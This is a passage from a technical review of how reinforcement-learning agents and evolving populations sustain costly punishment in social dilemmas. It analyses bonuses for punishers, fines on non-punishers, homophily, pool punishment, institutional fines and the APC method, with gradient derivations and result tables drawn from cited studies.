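A very large bonus could backfire if K is learning-aware. Unlike a naive learner, K could then deliberately punish just under a fifth of L's defections, so that L keeps defecting, and collect about 0.2(m − k) a round. This is more than the 2 units K gets from L's cooperation if m − k is more than 10.

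### Testing both sides of the condition

An experiment by Dasgupta and Musolesi comes close to a direct test. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds to an episode, and could punish after each round. Punishing took 10 from the punisher and 3 from its target. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. In the other, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. An agent that punished a cooperator got nothing back in either version.

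When the reward for punishing was 7, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. All of them learned to cooperate when it was 12. These agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and usually take the best one, instead of following a policy gradient. But like policy-gradient learners, they learned only from their own rewards, and punishing benefits both kinds of agent under the same condition.

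The experiment also tested whether a good reputation could make up for the 3 units a punisher lost. Cooperating raised an agent's public score by 1 and punishing a defector raised it by 2, while defecting lowered it by 1 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In half of the versions, agents used these scores to choose partners at the start of each episode, and popular agents played more games. In principle, a punisher could recover its loss through these extra games.

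Reputation and partner choice could support punishment once the reward made it profitable, but they did not make it profitable on their own. Timing is a likely reason, since an agent that punishes has to wait until the next episode for anyone to choose it as a partner. The network that decided whether to punish also had no information about reputations, because the researchers had found that including it reduced cooperation.

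### Partners and bystanders

Dasgupta and Musolesi set the payment at 12 and compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, in which a randomly chosen outsider decides whether to punish.

| Who can punish | Cooperation | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Lowest, and slowest to emerge | Highest | Common at first, then very rare |
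| Outsider | Higher and sooner | Lower | Less common at first, but never disappears |
| Both | Highest and soonest | Lowest | Never disappears |

With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, which gave their partners little reason to cooperate. They then learned that punishing benefited them only when the target was a defector, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350 but never became universal. Even with partner choice, about a tenth of the agents kept defecting, and without it, cooperation fluctuated as free riding and punishment rose and fell.

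Outsiders were more accurate at first, but they kept punishing some cooperators, at a loss of 10 each time. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread too fast for every agent to see enough defectors to learn from. When both partners and outsiders could punish, there were twice as many chances to punish a cooperator by mistake, so the most cooperative populations were also the poorest. A high cooperation rate therefore does not show that a bonus has made a group better off.

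### Practice from harmless rules

If agents need defectors to learn from, one option is to give them more rules to enforce. Köster and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents collect berries, some of which are taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked, and other agents earn a reward for punishing it. The researchers added a "silly rule", a taboo that benefits nobody. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, agents in worlds with silly rules were less likely to punish the innocent.

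*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a paper on the same idea, found that agents ate fewer taboo berries late in training when there were twice as many taboo berries. It attributes this to more exposure to the taboo and earlier punishment.

The slope of the punishment policy suggests why this could work, and also when it would do harm. Suppose L breaks a silly rule in a share s of rounds, and K uses the same punishment policy for both rules. The slope becomes

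$$(m-k)(1-x_L+s)$$

With m − k at 0.1 and defection at 1%, K needs 10,000 updates to raise its punishment policy from 0.3 to 0.4. If L also breaks a silly rule in 10% of rounds, K needs only about 900.

Without a bonus, the same extra practice teaches K to stop punishing, because adding rules only speeds up learning of whichever behaviour already earns more reward. At k = 0.5, exploration took about 5,100 rounds to reduce punishment from 0.455 to the threshold. With the silly rule, it would take about 460.

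Dasgupta and Musolesi also point out that berries were plentiful in this world, so the agents' own interests did not conflict with the group's. The results are evidence that extra rules help agents learn to enforce, but not that extra rules help a group escape a social dilemma.

### Fines that go to the punisher

The bonus for punishing can come from the defector. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) turns the penalty into a transfer, so the punisher gains whatever the punished agent loses. Punishing does not otherwise change the punisher's reward, so in the ring's terms k is 0 and m equals p. Even if punishing did reduce the punisher's reward by k, a transferred fine would leave the punisher better off whenever p is greater than k.

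Each agent chooses its own move and, at the same time, names a move to penalise. If its partner makes that move, the partner receives a penalty; otherwise, nothing happens. The agent is therefore guessing what its partner will do, and loses nothing if it guesses wrong.

The learners were again Q-learners, this time with simple tables of values. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 0.5 and a fine of 2, they consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds. Without fines, some pairs ended in mutual defection.

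Schmid and colleagues then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game. Each contributor paid 1 unit into a pot, which the game doubled and divided equally among all agents. With fines, cooperation rose above 90% in all three group sizes. But the fines were very large compared with what an agent lost by contributing. In the group of 64, that loss was about 0.97, and the most detailed results are for a fine of 160. The punishment threshold is then about 0.6%, so almost any punishing is enough to deter defection. The two-player game, with a threshold of 25%, is a more demanding test.

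In the group of 64, most agents also settled on penalising the less rewarding action. About 50 cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With about 60 cooperators in the group, penalising cooperation earns about 150 a round on average, while penalising defection earns about 10.

The other 50 agents could have earned far more by switching, but they probably failed to switch because they had almost stopped exploring. Schmid and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the two-player game, where they found no stable equilibrium analytically but the learners still settled on cooperation. If agents had kept exploring, many more of them might have learned to penalise cooperators.

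### When it pays to punish everyone

What would happen then is easy to work out in the ring. Let K punish cooperation as well, with probability z, and pay it the same bonus for any punishment. The slopes of its two punishment policies are

$$\frac{\partial V_K}{\partial y_K} = (m-k)(1-x_L), \qquad \frac{\partial V_K}{\partial z_K} = (m-k)\,x_L$$

If m is greater than k, neither slope is ever negative. K learns to punish whatever L does.

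Cooperating reduces L's punishment only if K punishes defection more often than cooperation. L is better off cooperating when y − z is greater than g/p, but this difference shrinks towards 0 if both probabilities keep rising towards 1. The group may cooperate for a while, but from any starting point it ends with everyone defecting and every defection punished. In the four-agent game with k = 0.5, each agent then earns 1 − 5 − 0.5 = −4.5 a round before its bonus, compared with 1 if nobody punished.

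Rewarding agents for punishing the wrong targets is therefore much worse than giving no reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi avoided the problem by giving no reward for punishing cooperators, so an agent that punished one ended up 10 units worse off. But this requires a program that can tell cooperation from defection, which is trivial to write for the prisoner's dilemma and much harder for a game where agents move around, planting and eating things.

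### Rewarding agents for following the group

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents learn what to punish. All the agents can see a public record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when it doesn't. The agents learn by A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic.

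Zapping uses up a turn but doesn't directly reduce the zapper's reward, so k is small. The target freezes for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards reduces the target's reward by 10.

One of the two test games has 16 agents and berries of three colours. A colour grows faster when it covers more of the field, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The bonus for punishing was 0.2, compared with 1 or 2 for eating a berry. In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and the bonus was 1, the same as the reward for an apple.

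Groups with the bonus coordinated better and earned more in both games, even though Vinitsky and colleagues left the bonuses out of the totals. The agents zapped at least as much as before, and more in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps.

The method can fail because the classifier learns what the group punishes, which may not be what harms the group. If agents happen to punish the wrong thing early on, the bonus reinforces the habit. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

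The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training. When they let it continue in the cleaning game, rewards rose early and then fell. One of their explanations is that agents were still zapping at random after most free riders had started cooperating, so the classifier was trained on examples of cooperators being zapped and learned to recommend zapping them. If this goes far enough, agents end up punishing everyone again. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) observed that outcome in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, where agents with a norm-based bonus came to punish every action.

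In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022), Yaman, Leibo and colleagues avoid the problem of motivation by giving agents no choice about whether to punish. The agents learn which role to take in a group, such as farmer or hunter. A table sets how much an agent in one role must reward or punish an agent in another, and every agent follows it. The simulation makes random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, after a deduction for complexity.

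The tables that emerged mostly redistributed income towards useful but badly paid roles, and groups using them earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic agents. In the ring, this would mean fixing y at whatever level suits the group. Punishment can't fade because no agent adjusts it. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm, a rule that requires everyone to enforce the other rules. Dasgupta and Musolesi object that the study doesn't model the metanorm, so it can't show whether agents would obey it.

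### Disliking being worse off

An agent may also have an incentive to punish if it is averse to others doing better. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents an aversion to unequal rewards. Schmid and colleagues say this promoted cooperation and helped agents connect their actions to delayed consequences.

A simple version for the ring subtracts from each agent's reward a times the average amount by which the other agents are ahead. Suppose again that only agent 2 defects, so it earns 7 and the others earn 4. Agent 1 is 3 units behind agent 2 and level with the other two agents, so the average is 1. If agent 1 punishes, agent 2 drops to 2 and agent 1 to 3.5. Agent 1 is now ahead of agent 2 but half a unit behind each of the other two, so the average is 1/3. Punishing therefore reduces the amount subtracted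 by 2a/3, which works like a bonus of that size. With k at 0.5, punishing is worthwhile for agent 1 if a is greater than 0.75.

Unlike an ordinary bonus, this motive vanishes when everyone defects. All the agents then earn 1, so nobody earns more than agent 1, and punishing would only put it behind agents 3 and 4. Resentment can help protect existing cooperation, but it gives agents no reason to start punishing when nobody cooperates. It also responds to income rather than behaviour, so in a game where luck matters, it would give agents a reason to punish a lucky cooperator.

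### Who supplies the motive

Rewarding agents for punishing does little to explain why self-interested agents would punish, because the designer has assumed the motive that needed explaining. Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing directly rewards the punisher.

The usual justification for this reward is that people seem to be motivated to punish. Yaman and colleagues cite experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which participants gave up some of their own money to punish free riders, and average contributions rose when punishment was possible. Vinitsky and colleagues build their agents on the assumption that people want to punish what their group disapproves of. Dasgupta and Musolesi add that many societies have let enforcers take an offender's property.

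This is a good defence of the bonus in a model of human groups, but it doesn't explain where the motive came from or justify a bonus of any particular size. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, for instance, a defector lost 3 units and its punisher received 12. Even if the punisher took everything the defector lost, the other 9 would have to come from somewhere else. If the group had to provide them, the second-order free-rider problem would return.

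An internal bonus like the one used by Vinitsky and colleagues doesn't need funding, because it exists only in the agent's learning rule. In the ring, even a selfish owner would install one. If K's owner cares only about K's actual payoffs, k = 0.5, the punishment policy is 0.34 and 1% of L's actions are random defections, then punishing lowers K's payoff by less than 0.002 a round, while L's cooperation is worth 2. The owner therefore gains by giving K a motive to punish that K would never have learned by itself.

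This depends on K being L's only watcher. If ten agents watched L, each owner could leave the bonus out and rely on the other nine.

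## Changing the group or the rules so that punishers are not exploited

Giving agents a bonus for punishing moves the second-order free-rider problem to their owners, because an owner can leave out the bonus and rely on the other nine. Another approach is to change the game so that agents no longer gain by leaving punishment to others, or to take the decision to punish away from them. Someone still has to bear the loss from punishing, and something has to keep the new rule in force.

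### Ten agents with four choices

Dong and colleagues studied such changes in a public goods game with ten REINFORCE agents. Each agent learns how often to take each of four actions:

- Contributing costs the agent 1 and adds 3 to a pot, which the game divides equally among everyone who takes part.
- Defecting gives the agent its share of the pot for nothing.
- Abstaining keeps the agent out of the game and pays a fixed 1.
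- Punishing means contributing and also fining defectors. A defector loses 2 times the share of agents that punish, and a punisher loses 0.35 times the share that defect.

Without the punishing action, the groups cycled from contributing to defecting to abstaining and back. Defectors earn more than contributors, so defection spreads until the pot is nearly empty and abstaining earns more than defecting. Once most agents abstain, a contributor shares the pot with few others and can earn up to 2, so contributing becomes attractive again.

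Punishing could break this cycle. By the paper's payoffs, if nobody abstains, contributing beats defecting when at least four of the other nine agents punish. But a punisher receives exactly what a contributor receives, minus the cost of punishing. The gradient for punishing minus the gradient for merely contributing is therefore

$$-\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{j,D}$$

where $\theta_{j,D}$ is the probability that agent j defects. (The paper's main text omits the division by n, which its appendix includes. The sign is the same either way.) If each of the other nine defects a third of the time, the difference is −0.105. This is the ring's $-k(1-x_L)$ again, with the whole group in place of one neighbour.

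Dong and colleagues conclude that no starting point leads to cooperation, and that changing any main parameter by 20% makes no difference. Some groups cycle forever.

The paper's gradients don't quite support this. Suppose every agent punishes 90% of the time and defects 10% of the time. The slope for defecting is then 0.81, compared with 1.70 for punishing. With a step size of 0.01, defection reaches zero after about 16 updates, while punishing has risen to about 95%. The difference between punishing and contributing is then zero, so the group stops changing. The paper's conclusion may cover only groups that would recover from a disturbance. This group would not, because any further defection gradually reduces punishing, as in the ring. The conclusion therefore holds in the long run for agents that keep exploring.

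### Fining agents that don't punish

In another version of the game, punishers also fine agents that contribute but don't punish, at the same rates as they fine defectors. Economists call this second-order punishment. If nobody abstains, punishing now earns more than contributing without punishing when at least two of the other nine agents punish, and more than defecting when at least five do.

The gradients now show a region of starting points that lead to full cooperation. Of the three runs in the paper's plot, one reached full cooperation and two cycled as before. Three runs are too few to estimate how often groups succeed, but they are consistent with the outcome depending on where a group starts.

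Punishers pay more than before as long as there are contributors to fine. Once everyone punishes, nobody pays anything, and the rule is stable because a lone agent that stopped punishing would lose 1.8 a round. In the ring, it would lose nothing.

This works partly because the agents can't fine defectors while sparing contributors. An agent that could do so would be a third-order free rider, because it would save the cost of fining contributors and nobody would fine it for that. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) warn that this regress has no end.

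They also point out that when everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, look just like punishers. These free riders can then become more common by chance until defectors can return safely. Dong and colleagues' model avoids this by letting punishers recognise second-order free riders even when there is no defector to punish.

### Making similar agents punish alike

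Dong and colleagues' own solution uses homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and does not need fines on contributors. Contributors and punishers act alike in the public goods game, so the researchers also push them towards the same choice about whether to punish. The method switches the less common of the two actions, punishing or not punishing, to the other with a probability of 0.2.

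When the others punish more often than they merely contribute, this adds a positive term to the difference between the two gradients:

$$-\frac{k}{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{j,D} + 2 \times 0.2 \times \min(\theta_{i,C},\,\theta_{i,P})$$

Suppose the other nine agents each defect 10% of the time, which puts punishing at a disadvantage of 0.0315. If agent i mostly punishes and contributes without punishing only 10% of the time, homophily's pull toward punishing is 0.04, so the agent learns to punish more. The pull weakens as contributing without punishing becomes rarer, and at this rate of defection it equals the disadvantage when agent i does so about 8% of the time. Homophily therefore limits second-order free riding but does not completely end it.

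Some starting points lead to cooperation again, and there are more of them than when contributors are fined. Stronger homophily increases their number, but only to about 40% of all possible starting points. Homophily also makes punishing disappear faster in a group where contributors who don't punish outnumber punishers.

Punishers still lose reward by punishing. The rule stays in force because the programmer adds the pull to every agent's update. A naive learner that could opt out of the pull would get more reward by doing so, since the pull makes it punish even when its own reward discourages punishing.

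### Homophily in longer games

The researchers then tried homophily in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents, and in Harvest with ten. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where agents leave more unpicked, and a stripped area stays bare until the next episode.

These agents were Q-learners. Each learned how to act and, separately, whether to reward, fine or ignore each of the others. Rewarding or fining another agent reduced the giver's own reward by a tenth of what the recipient gained or lost. An extra term in training pushed each agent to treat third parties as similar agents did. Agents counted as similar if they had harvested and cleaned by similar amounts over the last ten steps.

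Groups with this term learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. The alternatives did worse:

- Yang and colleagues' LIO learned to cooperate within 2 million steps in the three-agent Cleanup but was less effective in larger groups.
- Agents averse to inequality had unstable results in the five-agent Cleanup and did not learn to cooperate in Harvest.
- Agents that earned a bonus for influencing one another can learn to cooperate, but typically need about 100 million steps.

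Removing the homophily term lowered rewards sharply, and in the larger Cleanup games agents without it did worse than every alternative. One run with five agents shows why. Between about 2 million and 3.3 million steps, some agents rewarded those that cleaned the river while others ate the apples and gave nothing, and the group's total reward fluctuated. Later, all the harvesters rewarded the cleaners, and the group settled into three agents harvesting and two cleaning.

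This is good evidence that homophily can stop free riding on incentives, but weaker evidence about punishment, because the incentives that lasted in this run were rewards. The researchers also set the cost of giving incentives low so that agents would be willing to give them at all, and they did not let agents count the incentives they received when deciding what to give. Without that restriction, agents learned to reward one another heavily regardless of behaviour.

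### Competition between groups

Punishing can also survive without such a rule if groups compete. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) tried to explain why people punish defectors even in one-off encounters. Earlier models suggested that altruistic cooperation between unrelated individuals could last only in small groups, and punishing looked like just another form of altruism.

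Their explanation is that the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as defectors become rare, while the disadvantage of cooperating stays the same. In the four-agent game, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector however many others defect. With k at 0.5, a punisher earns 0.5 less than a plain cooperator when everyone defects, but only 0.005 less when one agent in a hundred does. When defectors are that rare, selection within the group works 200 times more strongly against cooperating than against punishing. If cooperative groups tend to displace uncooperative ones, even weak competition between groups can offset the punishers' small disadvantage.

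Punishers still lose reward by punishing, but punishment persists because their groups succeed. In a population of learning agents, a programmer could imitate this by copying the policies of successful groups into groups that had collapsed. That would probably delay the collapse of naive learners rather than prevent it, because copying can spread only the punishment policies that some group still has, and naive updates on average make punishment less likely in every group. In evolution, mutation produces new punishing policies. Learners would need an equivalent, such as random variation between groups.

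Some experimental evidence supports the role of competition between groups. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, while punishment of cooperators stayed the same. This doesn't show that competition is necessary, and Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without it.

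People can also recover from an early decline in punishing. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* reports experiments in which groups of ten formed lineages and behaviour passed down each lineage. In all four lineages where punishing cost 1 cent, people punished less at first and more later. A naive learner's average update does not produce this later increase. The experiments also suggest that a cost can be useful, because when punishing was free, people punished so severely that it sometimes reduced the group's earnings.

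### Paying for punishment in advance

Many societies leave punishing to an institution such as a police force, which members of the group pay for before anyone has done anything wrong. Researchers call this pool punishment, and call punishment by individuals peer punishment. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) explains that paying in advance makes free riders easy to spot, even if nobody has defected, because they have not paid into the fund.

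Pool punishers contribute to a punishment fund even when there is nobody to punish. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) notes that they therefore always earn less than cooperators who don't punish, while peer punishers earn the same as those cooperators once nobody defects.

For naive learners, this makes an unprotected fund worse than peer punishment. If each payment is G, the slope of an agent's expected payoff with respect to its probability of paying is −G, whatever the others do. With G at 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, that probability would fall from 0.4915 to 0.2 in about 290 updates. The same fall in the probability of punishing took about 29,000 updates under peer punishment, with the same cost and 1% defection.

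Fining agents that do not help fund punishment can reverse their advantage over those that do. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, groups of five play a public goods game in which each contributor gives up 1 and only the others benefit. Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 into a punishment fund. Every offender, including anyone who contributes but does not pay into the fund, loses 0.7 for each pool punisher in the group. If two others have paid, a contributor that does not pay saves 0.7 but loses 1.4. A naive learner in such a group would learn to pay, and would keep paying after everyone had stopped defecting. Exploration would not gradually reduce payments to the fund as it reduces peer punishment.

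The model uses imitation rather than policy gradients. Players copy others who earn more, occasionally switch strategies at random, and may stay out of the game for a fixed income. The table gives the long-run results for a population of 100 when players always copy higher earners and random switches are very rare.

| Punishment available | Fines for second-order free riders? | Long-run population |
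|---|---|---|
| Peer | With or without | 94% peer punishers |
| Pool | No | 14% pool punishers; the rest split equally between plain contributors, defectors and abstainers |
| Pool | Yes | All pool punishers |
| Both | No | 95% peer punishers |
| Both | Yes | All pool punishers |

Maintaining a stable fund reduces every player's earnings. If everyone contributes and pays into the fund, each player earns 1.3 a round, compared with 2 in a group of peer punishers with no defectors left. The fund stays in force because it also punishes anyone who doesn't pay into it.

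These results depend on players being free to abstain. If everyone has to take part, only defectors remain in the long run, with either form of punishment. Abstaining gives the population repeated chances to start again, because punishers can become established when there are few defectors. Dong and colleagues' learners could also abstain, but that didn't help. In the imitation model, a random switch can turn a player into a full-time punisher, whereas a policy gradient changes a learner's behaviour in small steps and doesn't push it towards punishing.

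Other work offers ways for punishment to get started. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) adds a matching fund that rewards cooperation. The rewards allow pool punishment to emerge in very large populations. They then disappear, and fines on second-order free riders sustain the punishment. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, object that most models assume that people punish independently, when people often punish a free rider as a group, and only when doing so is worthwhile.

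Researchers disagree about whether a punishment fund can survive without fines on non-payers when players interact only with their neighbours. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) found that spatial patterns can sustain pool punishers without such fines. The 2012 study found that pool punishment lasts only if the group also punishes second-order free riders severely enough to stop them from prevailing.

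Pool punishment also does not fully remove the regress. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* notes that models of pool punishment assume a central authority with sole control of the incentives, which rules out free riding at any higher level. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes the rule such an authority would apply, which is to punish free riding on any public good, including the authority's own upkeep. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how a group sets up its fund and who would oversee the enforcers.

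### An institution outside the game

Some models assume that a reliable authority exists. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (August 2026), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues model an institution that has its own budget and takes no part in the game, so the players can't outcompete it. They study whom the institution should punish.

The players are defectors, plain cooperators, peer punishers and peer rewarders. Peer rewarders cooperate and give up points to reward other cooperators. Ten thousand players are placed on a grid, where they play the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who score higher. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The institution can take 1 point per game from any type it chooses.

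Cooperation was highest when the institution fined only defectors. Fining peer punishers, either alone or together with peer rewarders, nearly eliminated cooperation, leaving less than with no institution. Peer punishers are cooperators, so these fines reduce cooperation directly and also remove much of what protects the remaining cooperators. When the institution fined both defectors and peer punishers, cooperation was higher than without an institution but lower than when it fined only defectors.

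The choice of target mattered only when peer incentives were strong relative to their cost. With a cost of 0.6, cooperation died out under every policy when a peer punishment or reward was worth 0.4 or 1. Even when it was worth 3, the best policy preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation.

The institution's small fine helps explain this. A defector facing a cooperator still gets 4 after paying it, compared with 3 for cooperating. A fine of more than 2 would have made cooperating better against any opponent, even without peer punishers. The results are therefore most relevant to weak institutions that rely on their members to help with enforcement. Such an institution might be tempted to suppress private punishment as vigilantism, which the model suggests could do great damage.

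Paying the peer punishers is another option. In a version without the grid, Nguyen and colleagues found that a reward of only 1/12 per game could make universal peer punishing stable, although universal defection remained stable too. The reward acts as a retainer, because punishers receive it whether or not anyone defects. In the ring, a retainer of s would change the slope of the punishment policy to

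$$s - k\,(1-x_L)$$

With s at 1/12 and k at 0.5, the agent learns to punish more whenever its neighbour defects less than one-sixth of the time. This would stop exploration from gradually reducing punishment. But the institution has to know which agents would punish a defector, and it can't observe this in a group without defectors.

### Punishment of cooperators

Sustaining punishment is useful only if it falls on defectors. People do sometimes punish cooperators, though *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes this as a small proportion of cases. Sigmund and colleagues leave punishment of cooperators out of their model.

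Naive learners that get no bonus tend to stop punishing cooperators on their own. When L cooperates 99% of the time and k is 0.5, K's slope for punishing cooperation is −0.495 and its slope for punishing defection is only −0.005, so K stops punishing cooperators long before it stops punishing defectors.

A rule that sustains punishment can remove this safeguard. Homophily makes an agent copy whatever similar agents do, including their mistakes. Fines on those who don't punish can enforce a harmful custom as easily as a useful one. Boyd and Richerson, whom Sigmund and colleagues cite for the idea of second-order punishment, made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

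### Making punishment automatic

In Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC, May 2026), Tang and colleagues give agents a fixed rule for punishing and let each agent work out for itself what counts as defection. This avoids both free riding and copied mistakes. The agents learn how to act using an ordinary policy gradient with a critic, but they do not learn whether to punish.

The method has four parts:

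1. Each agent trains a detector, a network that learns which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce the observer's own reward. It gives each action a probability, with more harmful actions getting higher ones. The detector then stays fixed while the agent learns how to act.
2. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. With two possible actions, that means above one half.
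3. The agent punishes a defection with a certain probability. The punishment is strongest for the most harmful action and milder for others.
4. That probability starts at 1 and then equals the share of earlier periods in which punishment seemed to work. A period counts as a failure if defection didn't fall, or stayed close to its past average, unless it was already rare.

In a game with partial contributions, an agent that gave nothing received the full punishment, while one that gave 0.1 received 79% of it and one that gave 0.2 received 70%. But the detector measures harm to the observer, not to the group, so the observer would punish an agent that helped everyone else at the observer's expense.

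The adjustable probability keeps agents from wasting punishment on an opponent that never changes, but it also lets a defector make punishment less likely by continuing to defect. Under the published formula, an agent that defects at a constant rate is punished with probability one half in the fourth period and one fifth in the seventh. FPGRL has the same weakness. A naive learner would not keep defecting in order to avoid punishment, but a learning-aware agent might.

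### Why the cost disappears from the proof

Tang and colleagues prove that APC agents learn to cooperate in a repeated public goods game. With their usual numbers, five agents each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. Write S for what an agent expects to receive from the others' contributions, B for what it expects to spend on punishing, and p for the penalty that each of the other four imposes on a defector. The expected rewards are

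$$\text{contributing: } S + 0.6 - 1 - B, \qquad \text{defecting: } S - 4p - B$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the slope for contributing, 4p − 0.4, which is positive when p is greater than 0.1. B cancels because the agent spends the same on punishing whether it contributes or defects.

This is the slope of the cooperation policy from the ring, except that punishment is certain instead of fading. There is no second slope because the agents have no punishment policy to learn. If they could learn whether to follow the rule, the slope for following it would be −B, and the second-order free-rider problem would return. Punishing still lowers each agent's own reward, and agents do it only because they are programmed to. For self-interested agents, compulsory punishment is just as large an assumption as the bonuses that Tang and colleagues reject.

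In practice, the cost of punishing still had some effect. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, the agents cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4. With a penalty of 0.2, they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less, although the proof predicts cooperation at any cost. This is probably because the amount an agent spends on punishing varies from round to round, and this noise can hide the advantage of contributing when it is small.

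### Tests in four games

Tang and colleagues also tested APC in four games played on grids, with five training runs each. In every game, a full-strength punishment took the same amount from the punisher as from its target. The last three columns show the group's total reward from the environment.

| Game | What cooperating means | Penalty and cost | Full APC | Untrained detector | Punishment probability fixed at 1 |
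|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Leaving the other agent's coins | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Clearing snow, which gives everyone 6 and costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt, 4 agents | Joining others to hunt a stag for a shared 10, instead of a hare for 1 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | Leaving forbidden berries worth 4, which reduce the value of ordinary ones from 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

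The detector is essential. The adaptive probability that gives the method its name made almost no difference, because when all the agents learn to avoid punishment, there is soon little left to punish. It mattered only against opponents with fixed behaviour, where agents without it kept losing reward by punishing defectors that never changed.

For comparison, the researchers added a punishing action to several existing methods. Ordinary policy-gradient agents with a critic did not learn to use it well in any of the four games and kept defecting. LOLA agents and agents with a bonus for influencing others partly cooperated in the Coin Game and were slower than APC agents to learn to clear snow. D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others, was the strongest alternative in the Coin Game and Snowdrift but did worse than the ordinary agents in Foraging.

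Bonuses for punishing were harmful. In the Coin Game, agents with a norm-based bonus punished every action, so they never learned to collect coins. Agents using Schmid and colleagues' method neglected the game to earn fines, and did worse than ordinary agents in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging.

The ordinary agents' failure fits the negative gradient on punishing, but the penalties also made the test very hard. In the Coin Game, taking the other agent's coin gains 1 and the penalty is 1.1, which puts the punishment threshold at about 91%. If the ring's equations applied, only about 0.4% of random starting points would lead to cooperation. APC agents start above the threshold because they initially punish every defection they detect.

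Self-interest can't explain all the failures. One comparison method had a separate network for punishing and trained both networks to maximise the whole group's reward, so its agents had no reason to free ride, but they still did not learn to punish effectively.

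## When naive learners keep punishing without a fix

The remedies so far give naive learners foresight, a bonus for punishing, or a rule they cannot learn to abandon. Some simple learners keep punishing without any of these. Each case below drops at least one assumption behind the 2008 result. The assumptions are that random behaviour affects only what agents do and not what they learn, that all agents learn at the same speed, that policies ignore earlier rounds, that punishing always lowers the punisher's reward, and that an agent can cooperate without punishing. (The ring calculations in this section are again original.)

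### Random changes to the punishers' policies

In the earlier exploration example, random defections gradually weakened punishment. Randomness can also sustain punishment if it changes the punishers' policies and not just their actions.

Gale and colleagues tested this in the ultimatum game, where refusing a low offer is the costly punishment. A responder's strategy is the lowest offer it will accept. In each population, a fixed share of players mistakes the game for another when learning and adopts a strategy at random. The table shows the most common long-run offer, out of 40 units, when all strategies start out equally common.

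| Share of proposers learning at random | Responders: 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Offers depend far more on the ratio between the proposers' and responders' noise levels than on the size of those levels. When the two populations are equally noisy, offers settle at 7, well above the minimum of 1. They settle at 9 when responders are at least ten times noisier than proposers, at 2 or 3 when proposers are ten times noisier, and at 1 when proposers are a hundred times noisier.

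Even the groups that end at 1 first spend some time at 7 or 9. Similarly, punishment in the ring can look stable before it fails.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders are probably the noisier side. People pay less attention to a choice when little depends on it, and a responder facing a low offer has little to lose by refusing. When they made each population's noise depend on what its players had at stake, responders were two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and offers settled at 9 in all 16 versions they tried.

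### The two-offer game

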